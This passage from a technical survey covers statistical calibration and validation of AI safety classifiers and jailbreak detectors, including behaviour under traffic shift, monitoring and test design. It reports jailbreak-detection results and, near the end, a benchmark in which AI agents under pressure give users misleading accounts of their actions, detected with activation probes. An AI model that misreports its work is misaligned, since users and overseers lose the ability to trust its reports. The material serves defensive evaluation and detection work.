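All these methods treat each case as separate evidence, but safety data sets often contain families of related cases. Testers fill one template with many harmful requests, translate an attack into several languages, or label every turn of one conversation. Suppose 1,000 prompts come from 50 templates, with 20 prompts each. If a developer randomly assigns 80% of the prompts to the development data and the rest to the test set, almost every template in the test set will also appear in development, so the test will measure performance on familiar templates.

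The remedy is to assign each family to a single set. *mlr Tutorial* (Schiffner, Richter and colleagues, 2016) describes a setting for this in a machine-learning package. The user marks observations that belong together, and the software keeps them on the same side of every split. Bista and colleagues removed emails with identical text, then found 16 near-duplicates across their sets and deleted them from the training and tuning data. Matching text finds copies but misses attacks that share a strategy but no wording, so developers should record where each prompt came from.

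What counts as a family depends on what will be new in deployment. If a service will keep serving the same customers, their prompts can appear in both sets. If it has to handle new customers, the developer should split by customer.

Related cases also weaken the conformal guarantee. Suppose the 1,000 prompts are harmless and come from 50 templates, and all 20 prompts from a template get the same score. With an α of 1%, the threshold is the 10th-highest score, which is the score of the top template. A prompt from a new template exceeds it with probability 1/51, or 2.0%, twice the target. The average guarantee fails because the calibration set contains no prompts from the new prompt's template, so the 1,001 prompts are not exchangeable.

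An operator can restore the guarantee by counting templates instead of prompts. With G templates, exchangeable with the new one, a valid p-value is

p = (1 + sum over templates of the share of prompts scoring at or above the new one) / (G + 1)

This p-value can't be lower than 1/(G + 1), so a 1% target needs at least 99 templates, however many prompts each one has.

When prompts from one template are related but not identical, a standard formula gives the approximate number of independent cases that they are worth:

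effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between false alarms on two prompts from the same template. With 1,000 prompts and 20 per template, the effective size is about 345 if ρ is 0.1 and about 95 if ρ is 0.5. With an effective size of 95, the realised false-positive rate for a 1% target has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, compared with 0.3 for 1,000 independent prompts. If ρ is 0.5, writing more prompts from the same 50 templates would barely help, because the effective size cannot exceed 100.

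## Does a calibrated threshold survive a change in traffic?

Conformal thresholds and the exact limits for abstention hold for new cases that resemble the calibration cases. When researchers have set a threshold on data from one source and applied it to data from another, the error rate has often been several times the target.

### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues aimed to flag 5% of harmless prompts when they set thresholds for their four jailbreak detectors and a simple baseline that measures how unusual a text is. They calibrated on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then counted false positives on ToxicChat, which contains prompts that real users sent to a chatbot. One of the detectors, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmless and malicious prompts. MTK's false-positive rate on new Dolly prompts stayed close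 to 5% with Llama 2, but on ToxicChat it ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the language model.

| Language model | FPR, threshold from Dolly | FPR, threshold from ToxicChat | Average recall over 12 types of attack | Recall, worst type | Recall, best type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.6% | 5.4% | 57.0% | 3.4% | 96.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.6% | 3.2% | 74.2% | 0.2% | 95.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.2% | 4.8% | 60.8% | 10.8% | 100% |
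| Vicuna 7B | 25.2% | 4.2% | 55.4% | 2.6% | 92.2% |

All rates are for ToxicChat, and the recall figures use the threshold from ToxicChat. The last two columns leave out attack types with fewer than 50 prompts.

The other detectors had similar trouble. On WildChat, a second collection of real users' prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model exceeded the 5% target. With only 200 calibration prompts, the rate could reach about 9% by chance, but most of the rates on ToxicChat were higher. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat instead of Dolly, the rate was lower, so the source of the prompts mattered, not just their number. Their threshold was the plain 95th percentile of the scores. With 200 prompts, the conformal threshold differs from it by about one rank, or half a percentage point, so it would have failed too.

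This happened partly because MTK and one of the other detectors, a probe, had other Dolly prompts among their reference or training examples. New Dolly prompts resembled those examples and scored low, which made the threshold too low for other traffic. A developer could easily miss this, because none of the prompts used to set the threshold appeared among the reference or training examples.

Recalibrating on ToxicChat brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but average recall fell from 96.5% to 57.0% with Llama 2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% with Llama 3. Much of the recall at the old threshold had come from flagging more prompts overall, whether toxic or benign.

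The remaining recall was very uneven. With Llama 3, MTK caught 0.2% of one type of attack, even though its AUROC for that type was 0.918. Attacks of one type can get nearly identical scores, so they may all fall just below the threshold. With Llama 2, recall on the same type rose from 11.4% to 100% when the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. With a calibration set of 200 prompts, the false-positive rate could vary that much by chance, so chance could determine whether the threshold misses most of these attacks or catches all of them.

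### From one benchmark to another

*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* reports a similar failure for models that judge images and text. The researchers used 8,109 training examples from UnsafeBench, a set of labelled images, to choose thresholds that gave the highest recall with a false-positive rate of at most 5%. They did this for two kinds of score, one from a single wording of the instructions and one averaged over 15 wordings, after applying probability calibration to both. On UnsafeBench's test set, the average false-positive rate across seven models was 5.1% for the single-wording score and 6.0% for the averaged score. On another benchmark, HoliSafe-Bench, the rates were 19.5% and 17.4%.

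The relative failure is worse at stricter targets. The figures are averages over the seven models for the 15-wording score without probability calibration. The first and last rows were calculated from the results for each model.

| Target FPR | Matching test set | Other benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 6.0% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 12.1% | 26.7% |

A fixed safety margin would not solve the problem, because some models fell below the target and others landed far above it, as the earlier ranges show. The new benchmark also changed the task, since UnsafeBench labels the image alone, while HoliSafe-Bench labels an image together with a user's question.

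Even a change of format can make a calibrated threshold produce more false alarms. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tests guardrails that judge AI agents' replies by text similarity. At their calibrated thresholds, the guardrails flagged none of the 192 harmless calibration replies from either of two models, Luna and Sol. On new request templates and source formats, they flagged 15 of 192 replies from Luna (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from Sol (35.9%). An earlier evaluation, in which the calibration and test replies shared templates, had produced no false alarms.

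### A change in what counts as harmful

Moderation policies differ between platforms and change over time. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests moderation models under three policies. Annotators sorted 2,000 prompts and 2,000 replies into five levels of severity. Half are benign, and the rest are spread evenly over the four higher levels. The strict policy allows only benign content, the moderate policy also allows the lowest level of risk, and the loose policy allows the lowest two levels above benign.

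A threshold calibrated under the strict policy can have a much higher false-positive rate under the loose one. Suppose it flags 1% of benign prompts and 60% of those at the next two levels. Under the strict policy, only the benign prompts count as harmless, so the false-positive rate is 1%. The loose policy also counts the next two levels as harmless. They make up a third of its harmless prompts, which raises the rate to about 21% even though the prompts and the classifier are the same.

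To test whether a new threshold solves the problem, Ding and colleagues chose a separate one for each policy on validation data. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts still fell from 83.0% under the strict policy to 67.1% under the loose one. Most of that drop could come from prevalence, since the share of harmful prompts falls from 50% to 25%. A classifier with error rates of 17% for both classes has an F1 of 83% when half the prompts are harmful and 71% when a quarter are. LlamaGuard3's F1 under the strict policy was 66.7%, the same as flagging every prompt would give.

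The results for replies are clearer evidence that the definition matters. Qwen3Guard's F1 on them rose from 69.2% under the strict policy to 79.5% under the loose one, even though fewer replies counted as harmful. Moving the threshold doesn't change how a classifier ranks content, and a classifier trained to separate allowed from forbidden content under one policy may not reliably rank severe violations above mild ones. Ding and colleagues trained their own model, FlexGuard, to score severity from 0 to 100, and its F1 on prompts stayed between 78.3% and 84.0% under the three policies.

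### An abstention threshold on new questions

Thresholds for abstaining can fail in the same way. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open language models on factual questions. The system gave a model's answer only if the model's probability that the answer was correct, after recalibration on labelled questions, was above 75%. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.75, so always abstaining would score 0.75.

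When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, the system answered 29% of the questions and scored below 0.75, so fewer than 75% of its answers must have been right. When Moon recalibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the threshold was too cautious. The relation between the model's confidence and its accuracy must have changed, because a different mix of easy and hard questions would not by itself make a well-calibrated confidence of 75% wrong. The analysis was exploratory and used a threshold based on probability calibration, but a conformal threshold would face the same problem.

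### How large the loss can be

The ranking argument behind conformal calibration fails if harmless prompts from new users tend to score higher than those in the calibration set. The new prompts then land in the top ranks too often, and the system flags too many of them.

The total variation distance limits the damage. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and the new traffic give to any one event. "A harmless prompt scores above the threshold" is such an event, so its probability can't change by more than this distance. The same holds after averaging over possible calibration sets:

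new false-positive rate ≤ α + total variation distance

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) makes this argument about coverage, which can fall by at most the same distance. The paper also notes that estimating the distance is impractical without knowing both distributions.

The bound can be useless when applied to the prompts themselves. If the old and new traffic share no prompts, the distance between them is 1, and the bound allows any error rate. But only the scores matter, and two very different sets of prompts can have similar scores. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) therefore states its bound in terms of scores and warns that the version for raw data can be much looser.

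The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance gives a tighter limit. It is the largest difference, at any one threshold, between the shares of two sets of scores that lie above it. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless scores above the threshold, so it can't change by more than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the old and new harmless scores. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) proves bounds of this type for conformal prediction. In one of its examples, the total variation bound allows coverage to fall by 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't fall by more than 1, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound still supports an interval with 90% coverage.

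MTK's false-positive rate rose from about 5% to 27.2% with Mistral, so the distance between the curated scores and the real users' scores must have been roughly 22 percentage points or more. Much smaller distances can push the rate well above a strict target, because the bound adds the distance to α. With a target of 1%, a distance of 2 points would allow a rate of up to 3%.

### Four kinds of change

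When the inputs change, people send a different mix of prompts, but the correct label for each prompt stays the same. Suppose 2% of a service's harmless traffic now comes from computer security students, and the classifier flags 60% of their prompts. If the false-positive rate for everyone else is still 1%, the overall rate becomes 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 60%, or about 2.2%. In the running example, false alarms would rise from 990 to about 2,160 a day.

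When only the prevalence of harmful prompts changes, the prompts in each class still resemble that class's calibration prompts. Class-conditional thresholds therefore keep their guarantees, but a single threshold for both classes can lose its coverage. In the blood–brain barrier data described earlier, overall coverage was 90.2%, but it would be about 81% if the two classes were equally common.

Whether a threshold meets a limit on wrong verdicts also depends on prevalence. If harmful prompts in the running example rose from 1% to 5% of traffic, recall and the false-positive rate would stay at 90% and 1%, but precision would rise from 48% to 83%. The share of passed prompts that are harmful would rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, so an operator who had limited that share to 0.2% would exceed the limit.

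When a new policy changes what counts as harmful, the old calibration labels become wrong and someone has to relabel the data. If only the boundary cases change, relabelling those may be enough.

Attackers have more reason than harmless users to change their prompts in response to the classifier's decisions, so the miss rate may rise while the false-positive rate holds. Recalibrating on the new attacks moves the threshold, which can prompt attackers to adapt again. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) models adaptation as functions that alter the inputs and uses total variation distance to study the effect on coverage. If adaptation converges, the distance between one round's data and the next shrinks, and so does the loss of coverage from calibrating on the previous round.

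The classifier can also change while the traffic stays the same. For example, updating the model whose activations a probe reads can change the probe's scores. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies such updates with the probe's threshold held fixed. It counts a probe as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubles or falls by at least half.

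### Noticing a change without labels

An operator needs no labels to compare recent scores with old ones. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a monitor that computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between a reference sample and the latest 100 or 200 scores. The monitor raises an alarm if the distance is larger than nearly all those seen in unchanged traffic.

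Leong ran 800 simulations with four safety classifiers and five kinds of change, each with 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every simulation, but in 13% of them it also raised a false alarm, either before the change or on a matching stream with no change. With a window of 100 scores, it took an average of 40 changed prompts to raise a valid alarm.

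Real changes are likely to be harder to detect than the simulated ones. Every simulated prompt after the change was of the new kind and nearly all were harmful, so the scores changed abruptly. A change that raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 2% could leave 99% of the scores unchanged. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, an operator would need about 18,400 scores to measure the whole distribution to within one percentage point.

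Harmless traffic can also set off the alarm if it is more varied than the calibration data. Leong calibrated the monitor for one classifier on a single kind of harmless prompt, then ran it on a mixture that included conversations, code and creative writing. False alarms rose from 4.3% to 23.4% of streams. Recalibrating on a representative mixture reduced them to 2.6%. No monitor of this kind can detect a new policy, because changing the labels does not change the scores.

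### Recalibrating on new traffic

The simplest fix is to collect new harmless examples and recalibrate the threshold on them, as Tehabsim and colleagues did. This restores the guarantee for traffic like the new examples. The minimum sample sizes given earlier still apply.

If harmful prompts are rare, an operator can bound the false-positive rate without any labels. They calibrate on recent traffic as if all of it were harmless, so the system flags at most a share α of all prompts on average. If a share π of the traffic is harmful, then

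false-positive rate ≤ α / (1 − π)

With α and π both at 1%, the limit is 1.01%. The drawback is that harmful prompts also count toward the permitted flags. In the running example, the system could flag only about 1,000 prompts a day, so catching 900 harmful ones would leave room for only 100 false alarms. Unless the classifier ranks prompts very well, recall will fall. The calculation also doesn't give the miss rate, and estimating that still requires labelled harmful examples from the new traffic.

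### Weighted conformal prediction

Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced weighted conformal prediction in 2019 for changes in inputs. It reuses the old calibration cases but gives more weight to those that are common in the new traffic. The weight of an input x is

w(x) = (probability of x in the new traffic) / (probability of x in the old traffic)

For a limit on false alarms, both probabilities refer to harmless prompts, and the p-value becomes

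p = (w(new case) + total weight of calibration cases scoring at or above it) / (w(new case) + total weight of all calibration cases)

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. The guarantee is exact if the weights are right and the correct label for each input hasn't changed.

Suppose the calibration set has 900 harmless prompts in English and 100 in Spanish, but harmless traffic is now half English and half Spanish. Each English prompt gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each Spanish one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5, so one Spanish prompt counts as much as nine English ones. With an α of 1%, the system flags a new Spanish prompt only if at most one Spanish calibration prompt, or nine English ones, score at least as high.

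Unequal weights make the calibration set less informative. Its effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

which is 360 in this example, compared with 1,000 actual prompts.

The method works poorly for inputs that were very rare in the old traffic. If a type of prompt made up 0.1% of the calibration set and makes up 20% of the new traffic, each prompt of that type gets a weight of 200. With 1,000 calibration prompts, the smallest possible p-value for a new prompt of this type is 200/1,200, or about 17%. With a 1% false-alarm target, the system could never flag such a prompt, however high its score. The bound on false alarms would still hold, but the system would miss every attack with the same weight.

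Weights can also depend on age instead of estimated probabilities. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* allows unequal weights and proves that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ

Here w̃ᵢ is calibration case i's share of the total weight, including the new case's weight. The distance dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the score sequence before and after swapping case i with the new case. If the two cases are exchangeable, the swap leaves the distribution unchanged and dᵢ is zero. Angelopoulos and colleagues also use this swap in their proof for weighted conformal prediction.

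An operator who expects gradual change can give older cases less weight, but this reduces the effective sample size. If each case counts 1% less than the one after it, the total weight never exceeds 100 times that of the new case. The smallest possible p-value is then 1%, so reducing the weights any faster would rule out a 1% target.

### When reweighting silently did nothing

The weights for a change in inputs have to be estimated. A common method is to train a second classifier to tell old prompts from new ones and derive each weight from the odds it gives. This requires no harm labels. Leong tested this method on four safety classifiers, using each one's activations as input to the second classifier. The calibration set had 300 prompts, each test had 200 changed prompts, and the target coverage was 90%.

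Coverage fell by up to 72.5 percentage points. The table gives rounded coverage for two of the changes. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases by rewording harmful prompts, and the jailbreaks come from public collections.

| Classifier | Before the change | Paraphrases | Paraphrases, reweighted | Jailbreaks | Jailbreaks, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 40% | 79% | 83% | 99% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 37% | 37% | 79% | 81% |
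| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17% | 19% | 54% | 56% |
| ShieldGemma | 92% | 19% | 20% | 69% | 77% |

Reweighting barely helped for three of the four classifiers. Each prompt's activations consisted of 768 to 4,096 numbers, enough for the second classifier to separate the old prompts from the new ones perfectly. It gave every calibration prompt almost no chance of being new, so they all received the minimum weight of 0.1, which Leong had set to keep the calculation stable. With all the weights equal, the new data had no influence on the threshold.

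The usual check, the effective sample size, would have missed the failure. It was 300, the highest possible value, which normally suggests that there is no problem with the weights. Coverage even rose slightly in some cases, at least partly because the formula gave the new prompt a fixed weight of 1, ten times that of a calibration prompt. This raised the threshold from about the 90th percentile to the 93rd.

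A linear classifier can separate 500 prompts in 768 dimensions into two groups almost regardless of how the groups differ. Leong demonstrated this for Text-Moderation by randomly splitting prompts from a single source into "old" and "new". The second classifier, which tries to tell the two apart, got 94% of its training examples right but had an AUROC of only 0.53 on unseen ones, close to guessing. Testing it on held-out prompts would show when it has only memorised its training data, but not when old and new prompts really differ so much that the old data are no help.

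Leong then used principal component analysis to reduce the activations to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights. On the public jailbreaks, coverage rose from about 56% to 89% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 90% for ShieldGemma. With 64 dimensions, reweighting failed again for ShieldGemma, and with 128 it failed for both. Leong did not test this fix on the other changes.

These figures don't isolate the effect of new wording. The calibration prompts were all harmless and the changed prompts were all harmful, so the labels changed as well as the inputs, as Leong acknowledges. Setting a threshold only from harmless examples doesn't guarantee any coverage of harmful ones, so even harmful prompts from the original source might have had low coverage. Some of the paraphrases were also GPT-4o refusals still labeled "harmful", so a classifier would be penalized for correctly classifying them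 as harmless.

The recovery is equally hard to interpret, because Leong did not measure the size of the prediction sets. DeBERTa's coverage was 99% on the jailbreaks, compared with 91% before the change, but it may have been abstaining on many more prompts. Reweighting harmless examples gives no information about how the classifier scores harmful ones, so the high coverage doesn't show that the method corrected for the change.

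### Adjusting the threshold after every mistake

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, doesn't try to estimate how the traffic has changed. It adjusts the error rate it aims for after each labelled case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target, αₜ is the rate used for case t, and γ is the step size. For a limit on false alarms, errₜ is 1 if the system flagged a harmless case and 0 if it let it pass. A false alarm makes the system less likely to flag later cases, and each harmless case that passes makes it slightly more likely to.

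The guarantee comes from adding up the updates. After T cases, αₜ has moved by γ times the difference between the permitted and the actual number of errors. It can't move far, because below 0 the system flags nothing and makes no more false alarms, and above 1 it flags everything, which pushes αₜ back down. The average error rate therefore differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

This holds for any sequence of cases, including cases from users who adapt to the system, but a strict target requires many labels. With α and α₁ at 1% and γ at 0.005, the observed rate is guaranteed to be within half a percentage point of the target only after about 39,800 labelled harmless cases.

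The average can also hide bad periods. With these settings, three false alarms in quick succession would take αₜ from 1% to below zero, and the system would flag nothing until about 97 harmless cases had passed. An attacker who could provoke false alarms might cause such a period on purpose. A smaller γ would prevent this, but the system would adapt more slowly to a change in traffic.

### Learning from a few labels

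Operators rarely learn the true label of a prompt that the system let through. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for systems that get a label only by sending the case to a person or a stronger model. The system either does that or returns a prediction set, so it gets no feedback on whether the sets it returns are right.

The method uses a fixed list of candidate thresholds. For a threshold m, the prediction set contains every label whose probability is within m of the highest label probability. If the set contains the true label, the reward R is 1 − m(1 − β), which is larger for smaller thresholds. Otherwise, R is 0. The operator chooses β to balance high coverage against small sets.

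The system requests a label with probability ε. When it does, it calculates the reward R that each candidate threshold would have received and adds 1 − (1 − R)/ε to that candidate's running total. Otherwise, it adds 1 to every total. The average addition is R, so the totals are unbiased estimates of the candidates' cumulative rewards even though the system receives few labels. It then chooses thresholds at random, strongly favouring those with high totals.

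For T cases and M candidate thresholds, the system asks for a share 1/∛T of the labels, and expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln M) + 1) / ∛T

Coverage here is averaged over the whole stream of cases, and a request for a label counts as a failure to cover. On a day with 100,000 prompts and 32 thresholds, the system would request about 2,150 labels, and the guaranteed coverage would be about 10 percentage points below β. Reducing the gap to one point would take about 105 million prompts.

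Skalse and colleagues tested the method on safety prompts with 14 labels, one for safe prompts and 13 for types of risk. They trained the classifier on ordinary prompts and applied it to prompts that disguise their purpose, which reduced its accuracy from 79% to 59%. Coverage stayed above the proven bound. It was 72% with β at 0.75 and 64 candidate thresholds, and the average set had about three labels. Adaptive conformal inference produced smaller sets at similar coverage, but it used the label of every prompt, while the new method used labels for about 5% of prompts.

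The bound applies to all labels together, so it has the same weakness as any single coverage target when harm is rare. The proof also assumes that the sequence of prompts is fixed in advance. Their writers may know the classifier and the method, but the proof doesn't cover users who respond to the system's decisions, for example by rewording a blocked prompt. Adaptive conformal inference allows for such users only if the operator learns the true label after every decision.

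## What would held-out and external validation need to show?

A classifier's error rate in use can differ from the reported one for three reasons. The developer may have chosen the threshold, or something else, by its results on the test data, which makes the reported rate too optimistic. The test set may have contained unusually easy or hard cases by chance, which is sampling error. And users may send different prompts from those in the test set. For the false-positive rate (FPR), the three effects add up:

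FPR in use − reported FPR = optimism + sampling error + effect of the change in traffic

Held-out validation removes the optimism that comes from choosing a threshold on the evaluation data, because nobody has used the held-out data to make choices. Its confidence interval shows how large the sampling error could be. Detecting a change in traffic requires external validation, because the held-out cases come from the same source as the development data.

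Suppose a developer tunes a threshold on 200 harmless prompts, of which the classifier flags two, and reports an FPR of 1.0%. On 10,000 unused prompts from the same source, the classifier flags 150, or 1.5%, with a 95% interval of 1.3% to 1.8%. On 10,000 harmless prompts from real users, it flags 400, or 4.0%. Of the 3-point increase, about 0.5 points come from optimism and luck together, and about 2.5 from the change in traffic. One held-out test can't separate optimism from luck, although the average optimism here is 0.49 points by the earlier formula, (k + 1)/(n + 1).

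Changes in traffic have multiplied some false positive rates by five, while tuning a threshold on a reasonably large data set has usually worsened results by a few points at most. A developer who already has a fair-sized held-out set will therefore often learn more by testing on data from a second source than by adding cases from the first.

### What to fix and date beforehand

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, ran a held-out test with most of the necessary precautions. Their system looks for faulty components in a simulated decision-making policy, but the test design also applies to safety classifiers. They used development data to pick a cut-off from a list of five, froze it along with the analysis plan, and then generated new data. They also decided in advance that the system would pass if the upper 95% limit on the share of healthy components reported as faulty was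 20% or less. It passed, reporting none of the 20 healthy components as faulty, which gives an upper limit of 13.9%.

Zhu and Chang based the decision on the 20 components because results for the same component are related. The components appeared in 54 combinations of component and operating condition. Treating these as 54 independent cases with no false reports would have given a more impressive limit of 5.4%.

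For a safety classifier, the dated record should cover everything that must be fixed before calibration, along with the thresholds, labelling policy, rules for excluding cases and pass mark. It should also include random seeds and reference examples, because changing them can change the results. MTK, a jailbreak detector, compares prompts with a bank of known ones. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew only that bank, MTK's recall on one type of attack with Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. They also ran the released code with 50 different seeds for each language model. The seed in the public release had the highest average AUROC for three of the four models and the second highest for the fourth. They draw no conclusion about how the developers chose those seeds, but a new seed would usually do worse.

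Annotators should label the test cases without seeing the classifier's scores. If they defer to it on borderline cases, both of its error rates will look too low. They also have to label some of the cases that the classifier passed, because labels for flagged cases alone give precision but not the miss rate.

The measured false positive rate (FPR) can depend as much on the labelling policy as on the threshold. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its Claude Fable 5 model into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. It intends its classifiers to allow benign requests but to block a large share of low-risk ones as a safety margin. Suppose that, of the requests in these two categories, 80% are benign and 20% are low-risk, and that the classifiers block 2% of the benign requests and 50% of the low-risk ones. The FPR is then 2% if only benign requests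 count as harmless, and 11.6% if low-risk requests do too.

Automatic labels also need checking. Tehabsim and colleagues reviewed 40 model outputs that an automatic evaluation on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, had counted as successful attacks. Only three met their stricter standard of actionable harm.

Results should be broken down by class, source, language and period, since a pooled rate may not describe any of them. Zhu and Chang ran a second detector, meant to notice changed conditions, on 45 batches of fault-free data. It raised no alarms on the 15 batches from the condition that matched its reference data, and 29 alarms on the 30 batches from the two conditions that differed, where an alarm was appropriate. Pooled, this is a 64% alarm rate, which could be mistaken for a false positive rate.

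### Counting the cases sent to review

A classifier that abstains can look much better if its developer leaves out the cases it didn't answer. Suppose a test gives these results.

| | Flagged | Passed | Sent to review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | 10 | 1,890 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Harmful prompts | 400 | 10 | 90 | 500 |

The classifier caught 400 of the 410 harmful prompts it answered, or 98%. When abstentions are included, it caught 80% of harmful prompts automatically, passed 2% and left 18% to reviewers. The exact 95% intervals are 76% to 83% for the share caught and 1.0% to 3.6% for the share passed. The FPR is 0.5%, with an interval of 0.2% to 0.9%.

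The answer rate and the selective risk also depend on the share of prompts that are harmful. In the test, a fifth are harmful, which gives an answer rate of 92.4% and a selective risk of 0.9%. If 1% of real traffic is harmful, the same classifier would answer 94.9% of prompts and be wrong on 0.5% of those. About 38% of its flags would be wrong, compared with 2.4% in the test. A report should give the counts for each class so operators can calculate the figures for their own traffic.

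Zhu and Chang report every abstention as a result instead of dropping the case or guessing. They abstained on 18 of 72 combinations of component and condition, 17 because there was too little reference data and one because there was too little data during the test.

### How many cases the test needs

If a classifier raises no false alarm on n harmless cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its FPR is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The limit drops below 1% at 299 cases, but most good classifiers would fail a test that small. One with a true FPR of 0.5% has a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a false alarm.

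A larger test can allow some false alarms. The table gives the largest number of false alarms at which we can still conclude, with 95% confidence, that the FPR is below 1%.

| Harmless cases | False alarms allowed | Chance of passing if the true FPR is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 79% | over 99% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 92% | over 99% |
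| 5,000 | 38 | over 99% | over 99% |

A threshold calibrated to give a 1% FPR on average will usually fail this test, because its true FPR is close to 1%. To have a good chance of passing, the developer needs a stricter threshold, such as the earlier one at the 5th-highest of 1,000 harmless scores, which has an expected FPR of 0.5%.

Reporting separate results for each group takes many more prompts. Testing ten languages with 2,000 harmless prompts each takes 20,000 prompts, and a classifier with a true FPR of 0.5% in every language would pass all ten tests only about 10% of the time. With 5,000 prompts per language, it would pass all ten about 95% of the time. The developer doesn't need to correct for multiple tests if the claim is that every language meets the 1% limit, because if even one language is really above it, the chance of passing all ten is at most 5%.

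To show with 95% confidence that a classifier's miss rate is below 5%, a test needs at least 59 harmful cases with no misses. A classifier with a true miss rate of 2% would pass that test 30% of the time. It would pass 63% of the time with 200 harmful cases and up to four misses allowed, and 97% of the time with 500 cases and up to 16 misses allowed. These figures assume independent cases, so prompts written from a few templates provide much less evidence.

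For external validation, the number of sources matters as well as the number of cases. Suppose a classifier stays within its limit on five outside sources, randomly sampled from the sources it will be used on. At 95% confidence, it could still exceed the limit on as many as 45% of those sources. Getting that upper bound below 10% would take 29 sources without a failure. Few developers will have so many, so a good external result is mainly evidence about the sources tested and others much like them.

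### Recall at a stated false-positive rate

The pass mark has to be defined for an operating point. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox. Some tasks put the agent under pressure, for example with a conflicting order or a broken tool. A language model then compared the agent's account with the record of its actions and labelled accounts that misled the user.

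The researchers also trained probes to detect the deception from the activations of an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. On 332 runs by Gemini agents, 37 of which contained an explicit false claim, the probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. Its recall depended heavily on the permitted false positive rate.

| FPR per turn | Deceptive runs detected | Recall | 95% interval for recall |
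|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 | 18.9% | 8% to 35% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 | 56.8% | 39% to 73% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 | 100% | 91% to 100% |

The high AUROC is compatible with this, because any classifier that catches every positive at a 5% FPR has an AUROC of at least 0.95, even if it catches none at a 1% FPR.

The two rates in the table also have different units. The FPR is the share of neutral turns flagged, while recall is the share of whole runs in which the probe raised an alarm. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a 1% FPR per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs of that length, and a 5% FPR about 56%. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would make the true shares lower, but an operator who reviews whole runs would need those shares measured directly. The labels came from Gemini 3.8 Flash, so recall here measures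 agreement with that model's judgements.

### What medical standards and AI guidance offer

Medical researchers already have checklists and tools for studies like these. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a checklist for reporting studies of clinical prediction models, and STARD-AI (2025) is one for studies of how accurately AI systems diagnose disease. PROBAST+AI (2025) helps reviewers judge whether a study of a prediction model is biased. QUADAS-2 (2011) does the same for studies of diagnostic tests, and one of its questions is whether the researchers set the threshold in advance.

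Tools such as QUADAS-2 don't prevent the problem if reviewers misapply them. *A tailored fit that doesn’t fit all* (Arredondo Montero, 2025) reviews the literature on thresholds tuned and tested on the same patients. Reviewers who use QUADAS-2 often see that a study reports a threshold, assume the researchers fixed it in advance, and rate the risk of bias as low. The article proposes five safeguards, all of which have counterparts for safety classifiers.

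| Safeguard for diagnostic studies | Counterpart for a safety classifier |
|---|---|
| State clearly whether the threshold was fixed in advance | Publish a dated record of the threshold and the rest of the system |
| Justify the choice of threshold | State how costly false alarms, misses and reviews are |
| Validate on independent data | Test on held-out data, then on another source or period |
| Report performance across thresholds | Give recall at several low FPRs, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5% |
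| Apply bias-assessment tools rigorously | Have an outsider check the dates and the handling of the test data |

The medical rules fall short for safety classifiers. Unlike patients taking a blood test, attackers reword their prompts to defeat the classifier. A validation result also applies only to the version tested, and a developer may retrain a classifier within weeks, while a blood test can stay the same for years.

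Guidance on AI evaluation mostly covers what models can do rather than how well classifiers guard them. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, invited comments until March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft about benchmark tests of language models. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes safeguard testing, including automated tests of refusals.

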